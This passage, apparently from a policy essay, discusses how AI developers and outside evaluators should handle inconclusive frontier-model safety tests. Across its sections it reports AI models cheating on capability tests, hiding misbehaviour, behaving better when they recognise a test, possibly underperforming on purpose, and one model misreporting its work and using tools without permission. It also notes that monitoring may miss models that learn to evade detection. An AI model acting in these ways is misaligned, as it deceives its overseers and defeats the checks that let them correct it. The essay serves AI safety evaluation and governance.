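That condition is the weak point in judgements like METR's. The cheating that affected METR's test could also have affected OpenAI's benchmark scores for GPT-5.6 Sol, and a model that deliberately underperformed for METR might do so for OpenAI as well. The trend has a different weakness, which is that a new model can depart from it. A new model can't distort the trend, because the trend comes from earlier models. Combining a trend with test scores therefore makes a better case than combining two sets of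 scores. In METR's case, the cheating is also mildly reassuring about deliberate underperformance, since a model that breaks the rules to raise its score is probably not trying to lower it.

### Apollo Research's refusal to judge Claude Opus 4.6

In February 2026, Apollo Research, which specialises in testing AI models for deception, came to the opposite decision about a different question. It tested Claude Opus 4.6 for misalignment, meaning a tendency to pursue goals its developer did not intend, and found nothing egregious. But it saw so much evaluation awareness that it judged little could be learned about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments. Reporting only the lack of bad behaviour would have reassured readers much more.

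Apollo's decision concerned alignment, which largely explains why it differed from METR's. A model that knows it is in a capability test may still do its best, so awareness is a problem only if the model uses it to underperform. In an alignment test, the evaluator wants to know how the model behaves when it thinks nobody is checking, and a model that knows it is being tested can't show this. Evaluators also have no long record of alignment measurements, comparable to METR's trend, from which to infer what a new model is probably like.

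Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports an experiment, run with OpenAI, in which researchers edited the o3 model's written reasoning to measure how much awareness of being tested changes its behaviour. Removing the passages in which o3 speculated about being tested raised its rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%. Inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. Awareness therefore made o3 look considerably better behaved than it was, but o3 still took covert actions in some tests.

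Whether more trials would help depends on how reliably the model recognises a test. Suppose a misaligned model misbehaves in 10% of the runs it believes are real use, and never when it recognises a test. If it recognises no tests, the chance that it behaves well in all of 100 runs is about 3 in 100,000. If it recognises a random 90% of tests, that chance rises to 37%, and the evaluator could compensate with ten times as many runs. If it recognises every test, a clean record of any length is no evidence that the model is safe. Evaluators seldom know which of these cases applies.

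Outside evaluators also can't tell whether a model is aware of being tested just by reading what it writes. Apollo Research cites Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, which found that the model put such awareness into words at a rate of 0.8%, while awareness visible only in its internal workings appeared at a rate of 6.5%. Apollo therefore wants outside evaluators to have the model's raw reasoning, versions with fewer safeguards, the ability to fine-tune the model, and access to its internal activations. Where a developer can suppress the internal signs of awareness during a test, Apollo wants outside evaluators to be able to do the same. Anthropic did this with Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, and saw some increase in certain kinds of misaligned behaviour.

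Apollo goes further and argues that evaluators must assume awareness is always present and materially affects any test conducted without such access. This seems a sensible default for reassuring results about alignment, but applying it to every result would be a mistake. A verified success at a dangerous task still shows that the model can do it, even if the model knew about the test. A failure deserves more suspicion, though how much depends on whether there is any sign that the model holds back.

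METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how an evaluator might separate the two questions. METR saw substantial situational awareness in the model, including reasoning about the test environment, and OpenAI told METR about incidents in which the model had misbehaved and tried to hide the misbehavior. METR based its conclusion about risk on capability, which it considered the more important limit on what current models could do.

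These incidents did reassure METR somewhat about alignment. Because OpenAI had caught and reported fairly overt misbehaviour, METR thought it likely that OpenAI would also catch more worrying tendencies, such as systematically seeking power. This argument is weaker than the one about capability, because monitoring that catches overt misbehaviour may still miss a model that hides its behaviour well. METR says that it could become more concerned if future models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to evade detection, and that a traditional test before release could not settle the matter.

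### A formal review of Google DeepMind's case

Evaluators who combine trends, benchmarks and observed behaviour would do better to use an explicit method. In April 2026, a group of outside reviewers, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, tried this in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They examined a safety case that Google DeepMind had published for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In this one, DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend.

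DeepMind argued that a misaligned model would need both the stealth of a top human expert and a basic awareness of its own situation to cause severe harm. It also argued that tests on proxy tasks showed Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these. Six reviewers spent about a day a week reviewing the argument for three months.

Two of the reviewers weighed the test evidence using confirmation theory, which can express the strength of evidence as a likelihood ratio. They decided against reporting point estimates because the required probabilities were highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. Adding up the evidence more precisely would also not have resolved the main disputes, which were about whether the tests measured the right thing and whether the results would carry over to real use.

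Overlap between tests can by itself change the answer substantially. Suppose three tests each favour "absent" by 3 to 1. If they are independent, together they favour it by 27 to 1, which turns even odds into a 96% probability. If they are three versions of the same test, together they favour it by only 3 to 1, which gives 75%. Barrett and colleagues found that DeepMind's stealth tests were less independent than their number suggested, but nobody could say exactly where they fell between these extremes.

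The reviewers therefore gave their judgements in words, on a scale from strong confirmation to disconfirmation. They found moderate confirmation that the model did not robustly show expert-level stealth on the tasks DeepMind had designed, but only weak confirmation of the broader claim that it lacked the stealth that would matter in real use. The results for situational awareness followed the same pattern. Separate grades are more informative here than a single overall grade, because they show that most of the doubt arises in going from test results to real use. In terms of the formula above, the reviewers were mainly unsure about v, which they could not calculate.

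Barrett and colleagues say that the exercise forced them to examine the evidence from different angles but that its outputs were "not directly useful". They recommend it to other reviewers only if time permits. Their most damaging findings came from outside the exercise. They looked for counterexamples to DeepMind's premise that severe harm requires great stealth, and found the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, in which a faulty software update that nobody had tried to hide crashed 8.5 million computers. If a single change that passes ordinary checks can do so much damage, evidence that a model is bad at stealth is less reassuring, however carefully one weighs it. They also found that DeepMind had not proved that the model wasn't deliberately underperforming.

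Numbers may still be useful here. Barrett and colleagues tried them on a case where validity was the main issue, and they had little contact with DeepMind. A likelihood ratio may be more useful for a narrower question, such as how much a positive control's results should raise confidence in one test. Even a rough range for v can show an evaluator that another thousand trials would waste money.

Without numbers, though, it is hard to tell a careful judgement from a convenient one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, complains that Anthropic ultimately decides by "vibes" whether a new model crosses a threshold. Anthropic gathers a lot of data, sees that the scores have risen moderately, and decides whether this is enough. Mowshowitz adds that the decisions are usually good. He agreed that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the higher biology threshold but disagreed with Anthropic's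 decision about the acceleration of AI research, and they had no agreed rule for showing which of them was wrong.

Mowshowitz proposes that Anthropic make clear what result would have triggered the threshold. In one biology exercise, graders estimated that the work expert teams did with Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 for the work done with Opus 5.5. No team's report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility. A reader can't tell whether 30 days, or a score of 6, would have changed Anthropic's mind. An evaluator could write down such figures before the test, without promising to follow them mechanically, and explain any departure from them. METR could likewise state in advance how far above the trend a model would have to be before the trend stopped counting as reassurance.

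This would make it harder to weaken the standard in small steps, but an evaluator could still miss a sudden change. Mowshowitz expects that someone will eventually find a way around the weaknesses that limit these models, and doubts that Anthropic's method would detect this beforehand. The trend wouldn't reveal it either, and the weaknesses testers had seen in earlier models would be the ones that had disappeared.

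## Whether published evaluations meet such a minimum

An evaluator needs 299 independent clean trials to rule out a rate of 1%, and 2,995 to rule out 0.1%. Kaur compared eight widely used public test suites with standards like these. The only thing Kaur took from each suite was its number of prompts. The harm rates are assumptions, anchored to published estimates and the same for every suite, so the results show what a test of that size could establish and nothing about how any model behaved. Five of the eight illustrate the range:

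| Suite | What it measures | Prompts | Chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% | Chance of a clean run at a true rate of 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | needless refusals of safe requests | 250 | 14.9% | 77.9% |
| StrongREJECT | harmful answers | 313 | – | 73.1% |
| HarmBench | harmful answers | 400 | 18.7% | 67.0% |
| AdvBench | harmful answers | 520 | 22.6% | 59.4% |
| SafetyBench | multiple-choice knowledge of safety | 2,100 | 59.3% | 12.2% |

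The fourth column gives the power of a comparison between two models, which is the chance of detecting a real difference. If a developer halved its model's harm rate, a comparison on AdvBench would miss the improvement more than three times in four. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 3,679 prompts for each model.

The last column gives the chance of a false clearance. If a model produces harmful output on one prompt in a thousand, a run of AdvBench would find no harmful output more than half the time. At a true rate of 1%, the chance of a clean run is below 5% for seven of the eight suites, so most of them are large enough to rule out a harm that common. They are too small to compare two models at that rate, which is harder. Kaur points out that a developer could at least publish the upper confidence bound, which is 0.57% for a clean run on AdvBench.

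The lowest and highest power figures both come from suites that aren't designed to elicit harmful answers. XSTest's 250 prompts are safe, and SafetyBench, which Kaur used in a filtered Chinese version, is a multiple-choice exam. Kaur includes them because people cite all eight suites to support the same kind of claim about deployment. That is a fair reason, but including them makes the range from 14.9% to 59.3% less informative than it looks.

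A bigger limitation is that AdvBench and similar suites mostly test whether a model complies with requests. A model that refuses all 520 prompts may still be capable of everything they request, so a clean run is weaker evidence that it lacks a dangerous capability than the table suggests. The prompts are also narrow. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 questions that ordinary users had put to chatbots, and found the suites' prompts more than three times as similar to each other as to the real questions. The comparison doesn't show how well the suites represent attackers. But a model probably responds similarly to similar prompts, which would make the true chances of false clearance higher than those in the table.

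Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published evaluation data and concluded that several widely cited evaluations reporting the absence of a capability had too little statistical power to support the accompanying policy claims. Whether an evaluation has enough power depends on the rate its claim implies, and claims of absence rarely state one. A hundred trials in which the capability never appears can rule out a rate of 3% but not 1%. A developer could reply that it never meant to rule out 1%, but this is convincing only if it stated the rate it did mean.

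### Nine documents from 2023 to 2025

A reader can't calculate any of these figures without the number of trials and the number of harmful results. Kaur looked for both in nine public documents about models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, the latest from May 2025. In this preliminary review, only one result across the nine documents had an exact numerator and denominator for a harm rate. None gave the correlation between trials.

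Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 gives both numbers, but they may not be enough. On 328 prompts, the model gave an answer worse than a standard refusal in four cases. Treating each prompt as a trial gives a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, and reported only how many prompts drew a harmful answer, not how many answers were harmful. Each of the four prompts could have drawn between one and five harmful answers, so the rate per answer could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%. Users would care about the rate per answer because they receive individual answers, and Anthropic could have published it without further testing.

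### The case for clearing o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro

In spring 2025, the more serious gap was in the reasoning. OpenAI's o3 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro did well on biology and chemistry tests, but both developers concluded that their models were below the threshold. Stein-Perlman (2025) examined the developers' arguments in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*.

OpenAI reported four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting for o3. It described the first as close to saturated, and o3 matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three. OpenAI said its models were very close to its High threshold for biology, but it didn't explain how it knew that o3 was still below the threshold, or what score would have changed that conclusion.

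For Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google DeepMind published results on six multiple-choice tests and mentioned some open-ended red-teaming. It judged that the model did not yet "consistently or completely" help people through the key bottlenecks, but did not compare the model's performance with that of humans. As Stein-Perlman complains, a reader couldn't tell whether the company thought the model was weaker than an expert or thought it was safe even if it was stronger.

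In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) later added the missing comparison with human experts. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. The comparison somewhat overstates the model's relative performance, because on the virology test the experts had to select every correct answer, while the model only had to find one.

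The same virology test caused a different problem in OpenAI's evaluation of o3. OpenAI used the easier format, in which o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. When SecureBio, the biosecurity non-profit behind the test, ran both models in the harder format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. SecureBio only published its recommended format after OpenAI's report came out, so OpenAI hadn't ignored it. Still, the identical scores would have led readers to conclude wrongly that o3 was no better than o1.

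An evidence minimum based on the number of trials would have caught neither problem. Even if each o3 test had contained ten thousand questions, OpenAI would still have needed to explain why a model that beats experts can't help a novice. There may well be a good explanation, since answering questions is very different from working in a laboratory, and the trial with 153 novices later gave it some support. But once a model passes a test meant to rule out a capability, a verdict of "absent" has to rest on other evidence, and neither company presented enough of it for outsiders to judge.

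Models sometimes scored low because of weak elicitation. In one of Stein-Perlman's examples, a model scored about 0.15 on Google DeepMind's only test of AI research ability, then about 0.72 when the company recalculated the score to allow several attempts. Meta had ruled out dangerous hacking ability partly because its model scored 5% on a set of tasks, but other researchers raised that score to 100% with better elicitation. Stein-Perlman admits to cherry-picking these cases, and public information doesn't allow a systematic count, but they show that elicitation alone can move a score by more than any sampling error would.

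These arguments are now history. OpenAI took a different approach in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence.

### What STREAM asks developers to report

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a standard for describing chemical and biological benchmarks in model reports, after consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. For each benchmark, the standard asks for:

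- the threat model, an example question, and the results that would rule the capability in or out
- the number of questions, how they were scored, and any checks on the graders
- the exact version of the model, the safeguards that were active, and the elicitation methods
- average or best scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs, and results under other conditions
- human performance on the same test, or a reason for leaving it out

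For the report as a whole, it asks how the results led to the conclusion, how long people had to interpret them before release, and whether anyone notably disagreed. It also asks which results would have led to a different conclusion (the falsification conditions) and whether the developer registered these conditions before testing.

Reed and colleagues, who all helped to write the standard, used it to score the reports on o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. For most tests, two of them scored the report separately, then all three settled any disagreements. They also invited the companies to object. No test in the Gemini report met more than 5 of the 19 criteria that applied to it, even partially. The best-reported test for Opus 4 met 11 of 23, and one test for o3 met 11 of 20. Across the three reports, 16 of the 23 criteria were met at least partially at least once, so each developer could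 have improved a lot by copying the others. But none of the reports gave an example question, full details of elicitation, or falsification conditions.

McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM covers the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the test or its conclusion. It therefore does not set a minimum for evidence. A developer could get full marks for perfectly describing a test with only 20 attempts. The first version also leaves out red-teaming and uplift trials, which now matter more than benchmarks for some verdicts.

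Kaur proposes a reporting template that is closer to a minimum. It has 22 fields for each category of harm, including the strongest claim a test of this design can support, how often the test detects the capability in a positive control, how often it gives a false alarm, and the likelihood ratio of the result. A reader could compare these numbers directly with a standard set beforehand. However, the template is for null results, so it would have been little help with o3, which had passed its tests.

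### The system card for Claude Mythos 5.1

Developers now publish more. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gives a level of "notable capability" for each automated test in biology:

| Threshold | Test | Notable level | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CB-1 | Two long virology tasks | above 0.80 | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| CB-1 | Virology questions with images | expert average of 0.221 | 0.58 |
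| CB-1 | Designing DNA that evades screening | all five criteria for all ten pathogens | one pathogen |
| CB-2 | Modelling and designing RNA sequences | average above the 75th percentile of people; a second level is above the best person | above the first level |
| CB-2 | Predicting which altered virus shells will assemble | better than a standard protein model | above |

It also gives several sample sizes. The model made eight attempts at the RNA task, and Anthropic compared them with the results of 57 people from the top of the American job market in machine learning for biology. In a separate exercise, five teams, each with one biologist and one AI specialist, had 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease.

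Mythos 5.1 passed both tests for CB-2, the threshold for developing novel weapons, but Anthropic concluded that it had not crossed CB-2. Passing is consistent with that verdict because Anthropic calls the tests "necessary but insufficient". A model that failed them would probably lack the capability, but one that passes might lack it too. The tests with stated levels therefore no longer support the verdict, which depends instead on red-teamers' findings that the model rarely had new ideas, showed poor strategic judgement, sometimes misrepresented the literature, and made badly calibrated plans.

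Anthropic doesn't say what result from that evidence would have reversed the verdict. Experts rated how much the model helped them on a scale from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. Nobody has yet given a model a 4, which suggests that a 4 would have some influence on the verdict. Anthropic doesn't say whether a single 4 would be enough to reverse it, or how it would combine scores that disagree. The scores differed widely in chemistry, where two experts compared Mythos 5.1 to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it 0.

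The crop disease exercise is perhaps the closest to what CB-2 describes, a model standing in for scarce experts. Two of the five teams had a specialist in plant disease. Those two teams scored slightly higher, but the graders couldn't reliably tell their work from that of the other three, and the best team without a specialist beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Anthropic agrees that the non-specialists largely overcame their lack of expertise in this scenario. That is some evidence for "present", though five teams are very few and the task was defensive. The result would be easier to weigh if Anthropic had written down beforehand what gap it expected between the teams if the model were below the threshold.

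Two further details make the verdict of "absent" less secure. First, one of the eight attempts at the RNA task predicted the sequences' measured scores better than the best of the 57 people. Anthropic's higher level uses the average attempt, but someone designing a weapon could run the model many times and benefit from an occasional excellent result if they could recognise it. One success in eight is compatible with a true rate from 0.3% to 53%. Second, red-teamers generally used an earlier version of the model, trained not to refuse, which Anthropic suspects had more pronounced weaknesses than the final one. Anthropic says this modestly reduces its confidence.

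The threshold for automated R&D includes a figure, a doubling in the pace of AI progress, but the public version of Anthropic's August risk report leaves out many of the measurements that would show how close the company is to it. In biology, by contrast, readers can see most of the scores but not the rule for turning them into a verdict.

The card also contains something close to an insufficient-evidence result. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result "inconclusive" because the test seemed saturated and used simulated people as targets. Both are good reasons to distrust the score. However, Anthropic gave them to explain a high score, and its conclusion would be more convincing if it had said before the test that a saturated result would count as inconclusive.

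### Why developers leave things out

Developers have two main defences. The first is that a test is only one input to a wider judgement, so no single score should decide the verdict. Anthropic argues that its automated tests are necessarily limited. They may miss a general improvement that makes biological research more productive. They may also miss how awkward the model is to use in real research, because they are designed to bring out particular skills. If so, a fixed pass mark could make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. The second defence is that the thresholds are still changing. Anthropic's August risk report lists a revision to its threshold for novel weapons, and it is hard to commit to a decisive result for a threshold that may soon be redefined.

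Reed and colleagues accept that developers can have good reasons to prefer a broad judgement, and that such a judgement is harder to register in advance. They suggest that developers publish an indicative set of results that would point to a substantially higher risk than expected, while staying free to interpret the evidence differently once they have it. This seems a modest request, since OpenAI already sets "indicative thresholds" internally and would only have to publish them.

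The other defence of withholding details is security, since an account of how testers got dangerous help from a model could show an attacker how to do the same. Published questions can also end up in the training data of later models, and elicitation methods may be commercially valuable. These are sound reasons to withhold prompts and protocols, but they hardly apply to the number of trials, the number of experts, or the score that would have changed the verdict. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning that a developer would have reconsidered if two out of six experts had given the model a 4.

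For the details that really are sensitive, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers show them to an independent third party, such as a government institute, and print its statement in the report. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, would also tie the strength of a claim to who has been able to check it. They propose three tiers for papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference:

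- If anyone can rerun the evaluation, the claim gets full empirical support.
- If only confidential reviewers can examine it, the claim is strong but qualified.
- If nobody outside can examine it, the authors may mention the result as context but may not use it to say that a model is below a threshold.

The third rule is a kind of evidence minimum, based on access rather than the number of trials. It would not apply to the documents that matter most, system cards, because developers publish these themselves instead of submitting them to conferences. Vishwarupe and colleagues point to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026 with a technical report, a risk assessment and evaluations by outside bodies. They consider this the most cooperative disclosure they could find, but outsiders still couldn't reproduce the safety claims, partly because key sections of the risk assessment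 were redacted.

If developers adopted the tiers for system cards, few claims should need to fall into the third. Vishwarupe and colleagues suggest that some evidence, such as live tests of whether a model will help with weapons, might be too sensitive even for confidential review. But the UK AI Security Institute already evaluates unreleased models, and a developer that gives it access to one could probably share the test as well.

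## What should follow when no verdict is given

A developer can report a test in full and still have no verdict, so it needs a rule for what to do with the model. Under a release rule, the developer may release the model unless someone has shown that it is dangerous. Under a hold rule, the developer keeps the model back until someone has shown that it is safe. Under a retest rule, the developer may offer the model in a restricted form, but an evaluator has to test it again by a set date.

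### Who pays for the doubt

The release rule makes the most sense when nobody could realistically meet the standard for "absent". In the earlier example of 1,000 expected attempts at misuse, clearing the model took about 28,400 clean trials, and a developer with a useful product could wait a very long time to get them. Release also produces evidence, because many users will find things that a few testers missed. But the public bears the risk of a missed capability, and the victims may never have used the model. The rule is easier to defend if the developer can withdraw the model when problems appear, which it can't do once people have downloaded a copy.

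Under the hold rule, the developer loses sales until the evidence arrives. It is also the party that can do most to remove the doubt, because it controls the model, everyone else's access to it and most of the testing budget. Customers who might have used the model, including network defenders, lose out too. This seems fair for irreversible harms, as long as someone can get the missing evidence. If no test could supply it, the hold could last indefinitely while less careful competitors keep releasing models.

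A hold on release also protects people less than it appears to, because the developer can still use the model internally. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports a debate at both companies about keeping future frontier models for internal use only. Unreleased models were behind the break-in at Hugging Face, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A hold would therefore have to limit what the developer's own staff and AI agents can do with the model.

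The retest rule divides the burden among the developer, the users who have to wait, and the people exposed to whatever gets past the restrictions. The rule is practical because developers already sell restricted versions. Anthropic, for example, offers one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1 is open to everyone and has extra safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards and is open only to vetted people and organisations.

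Whether restriction is better than the alternatives depends on how well it works. Let q be the probability that the capability is present, H the weekly harm if it is present and the model is unrestricted, and B the weekly benefit of a full release. Suppose the restriction lets through a fraction s of the harm and gives up a fraction r of the benefit. The expected weekly losses are:

- releasing the model: qH
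- holding it: B
- restricting it: qsH + rB

Restricting has the lowest expected loss when

rB/[(1 − s)H] < q < (1 − r)B/(sH)

If H is 100 times B, and the restriction lets through 5% of the harm and gives up 30% of the benefit, this range runs from about 0.3% to 14%. The 11% that the evaluator assigned to q after 20 failures falls inside it, and the losses are 11B for releasing, B for holding and 0.85B for restricting. The range exists only if r + s is less than 1, so a restriction that stops half the harm but gives up 60% of the benefit is never the best choice, however uncertain the evaluator is.

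### What each rule rewards

Suppose again that a capable model succeeds on one attempt in ten, that any verified success means "present", and that 29 attempts without a success are enough for "absent". Under the release rule, a developer with a capable model has a 5% chance of being able to release it if the developer allows all 29 attempts, and a 59% chance if it allows only five. A developer can respond to this incentive without being dishonest, just by being slow to arrange access or reluctant to pay for more testing.

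Under the hold rule, the developer gains nothing from five clean attempts, so it wants the evaluator to have enough time and access to finish. But it still benefits from weak elicitation. If poor tools lower a capable model's success rate from 10% to 1%, all 29 attempts will be clean 75% of the time. A hold rule therefore works well only if the evidence minimum covers the quality of the test as well as its length, for example by requiring the evaluator to find the capability in a positive control.

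The incentives under a retest rule depend on what happens if there is still no verdict on the set date. Suppose a developer thinks a thorough test has a 40% chance of finding the capability, and that it would lose 50 weeks of sales if the capability were found. Its expected loss from the test is 20 weeks of sales. If the model goes on general release on the set date even without a verdict, the developer would rather wait out any delay shorter than 20 weeks than cooperate with the test.

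| What follows if there is no verdict | What the developer gains from | What the evaluator can do by declining |
|---|---|---|
| Release | short tests, weak elicitation and limited access | almost nothing |
| Hold | enough access to finish the test, but still weak elicitation | delay the release |
| Restriction, then release at the deadline | stalling until the deadline | delay full release for a limited time |
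| Restriction, then a hold at the deadline | supplying the missing evidence early | delay the release, with more power as the deadline approaches |

The option in the last row seems best for severe harms, but it gives the evaluator considerable power. An evaluator that wants more funding or dislikes the developer could keep finding reasons to decline.

### Two releases and a cancelled one

Apollo Research declined to give a verdict on Claude Opus 4.6, but Anthropic still released the model that same month, February 2026. The system card contains Anthropic's own alignment assessment, which covers sabotage and evaluation awareness, among other subjects. Anthropic also wrote a separate sabotage risk report, dated 11 February. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy, received a revised version on 3 March and published its review on 12 March. This provided further outside scrutiny after Apollo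 declined, but people had already been using the model for weeks by the time the review was published.

*when the evaluator becomes the evaluated*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, complains that the system card treats Apollo's withdrawal as a procedural footnote. It adds that other formal tests had stopped giving clear answers. On one AI research task with a threshold of a 100-fold speedup, an experimental set-up with the model reached 427-fold. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* accepts that releasing the model was right but warns that the process for making such decisions is breaking down. These views are compatible, because Anthropic may have had enough other evidence to justify the release even though the lack of a verdict from Apollo, an outside evaluator, had no visible effect on it.

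Anthropic's "inconclusive" result on harmful manipulation is a more direct example, because the developer itself declined to give a verdict on a dangerous capability. Anthropic sets two tiers for this risk. A model reaches Tier 2 if it can run a deceptive influence operation from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight, and can build trust with people and change their beliefs over the long term without their noticing.

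The test had a version of Mythos 5.1 with reduced safety training run two simulated campaigns lasting several weeks, one to depress turnout for a candidate and the other to inflame social divisions. Its median scores were 29.5 and 28.5 out of 32, up from 24 and 23.5 for Mythos 5. These scores are in the range Anthropic associates with Tier 2, but the company did not believe the model had "conclusively surpassed" the threshold. Anthropic released the model, said it was still improving its safeguards, and promised a more realistic test without giving a date.

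The release rule requires conclusive proof that a capability is present. Anthropic was more cautious in biology, where it judged that Mythos 5.1 had not reached the threshold for novel weapons but still kept stronger safeguards than it had applied to weaker models. The difference may be reasonable, since a biological weapon could do more damage than an influence campaign, and the fully trained model refused to take part in either campaign. But Anthropic doesn't give these as its reasons. Three weeks later it released Claude Opus 5.5, which it describes as slightly less capable than Mythos 5.1 on the same kind of test and more capable than Claude Opus 5.

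OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to stop the release of GPT-6.1 Astra looks at first like a hold rule in action. Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Jain told Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, that the model was less honest with users than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. She also said it was worse about pushing ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools even where that might be unsafe.

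OpenAI therefore gave a bad result as its reason, so the case is not a precedent for holding a model back because of doubt. The case also concerned how the model behaved more than whether it had a dangerous capability. OpenAI's pause in training its most advanced models the week before is a closer precedent. According to Beaumont, OpenAI said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", so doubt alone was enough to continue the pause.

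In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Andrea Baronchelli, who studies complex systems, compares halting the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra to keeping a car off the market when its brakes sometimes fail. GPT-6.1 Astra had a known fault, whereas a model without a verdict is more like a car whose brakes nobody has managed to test. Most people would want that car kept off the road too. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford, welcomed the halt but wanted independent oversight, so that such choices don't depend on a company's voluntary process.

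### Access, editing and the evaluator's own interests

Evaluators sometimes reach no verdict because they get too little time. METR had ten business days of access to each model for its work on Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. In that time, one team could run five two-day red-teaming campaigns in a row. At the 90% detection rate in the earlier example, two failed campaigns would bring the likelihood ratio down to the regulator's 0.01, but at 30% even five would only bring it down to 0.17. Ten business days is also too short for a trial like the one with 153 novices, which ran for eight weeks.

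Developers can also influence how an evaluator describes its doubts. For both models, METR drafted a summary, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. The same arrangement applied to Claude Mythos 5.2, for which METR published its 23 September observations on 9 November. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) had only an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential information and leave the conclusions alone. METR has not reported that either company softened its findings. Still, an evaluator should be able to report insufficient evidence without depending on the developer's goodwill.

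The terms of METR's November assessment of Anthropic were better because they let METR tell readers whether its findings depended on redacted information. This matters because redaction can vary a lot. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR could say that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it noted. Anthropic redacted much more in November, and said it was targeting information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

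Declining to give a verdict could also hurt the evaluator, because an angry developer could withdraw its access and tokens and not let the evaluator test its next closed model before release. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 evaluation reports from March 2023 to September 2026. METR produced 12 of them in partnership with developers, and the other three covered DeepSeek and Qwen models, which anyone can download. METR accepts no payment for this work, but it uses access and tokens from companies for its research and engineering as well as for evaluations.

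Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced in October 2026 that a METR team had started to receive employee-like access. This access could remove one common reason for a non-verdict, since an embedded team can ask for internal data that an outside team never sees. It is also something METR could lose.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a building that hosts some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant with such ties might have to step aside from an audit. Anthropic's power to revoke access seems a more serious problem than these ties. METR could hire people with no ties to the industry, but they would still need Anthropic's permission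 to keep working.

Fear of a lawsuit after a false clearance can make declining look safer to an evaluator, but if a non-verdict blocks a release, the developer may blame the evaluator for lost sales. METR warned readers not to treat its work on GPT-5.6 Sol as formal oversight, which also limits what they can hold it responsible for. That is fair for a voluntary pilot, but a regulator that relied on such evaluations would need someone to accept responsibility for them. The regulator could protect evaluators from legal claims when they follow a plan published before the test, and hold them responsible when they depart from it without explanation.

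### The EU code and the White House accord

Developers can use the European Union's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the Code's safety and security chapter, developers should go ahead with a model only if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable. They must leave a safety margin for uncertainty, including the possibility that weak elicitation made the model look less capable than it is.

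This is close to a hold rule, although the developer makes the determination itself. The code has no category for an inconclusive finding, so a developer in doubt still has to judge the risk acceptable or unacceptable. Anthropic's two manipulation tiers come from the framework it uses to comply with the code. Anthropic could argue that, because of its safeguards, the risk from Mythos 5.1 would be acceptable even at Tier 2. That argument would fit the code better than relying on the lack of conclusive proof.

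According to Anthropic, companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A pledge to work with an auditor doesn't settle what a company should do when the auditor can't reach a conclusion.

Each company could agree with its auditor in advance on what happens if the auditor gives no verdict. If the auditor only checks whether the company follows its own procedures, a company with no procedure for this case could pass the audit while leaving the question of a dangerous capability unresolved. Financial auditors can issue a formal "disclaimer of opinion" when they can't get enough evidence to judge a company's accounts. If the evidence is missing because managers limited what the auditor could see, international auditing standards require the auditor to ask them to remove the limit. AI auditors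 could likewise be allowed to disclaim an opinion and be required to ask companies to remove such limits.

### Putting an end date on the doubt

A developer and an evaluator can agree before testing on what will follow a non-verdict. This stops the developer from choosing the convenient consequence once it has seen the results. The consequence should also depend on why the evidence fell short, so that nobody profits from a gap they caused. For a severe harm, the plan could look like this:

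| Why there is no verdict | Until the retest | If there is still no verdict at the deadline |
|---|---|---|
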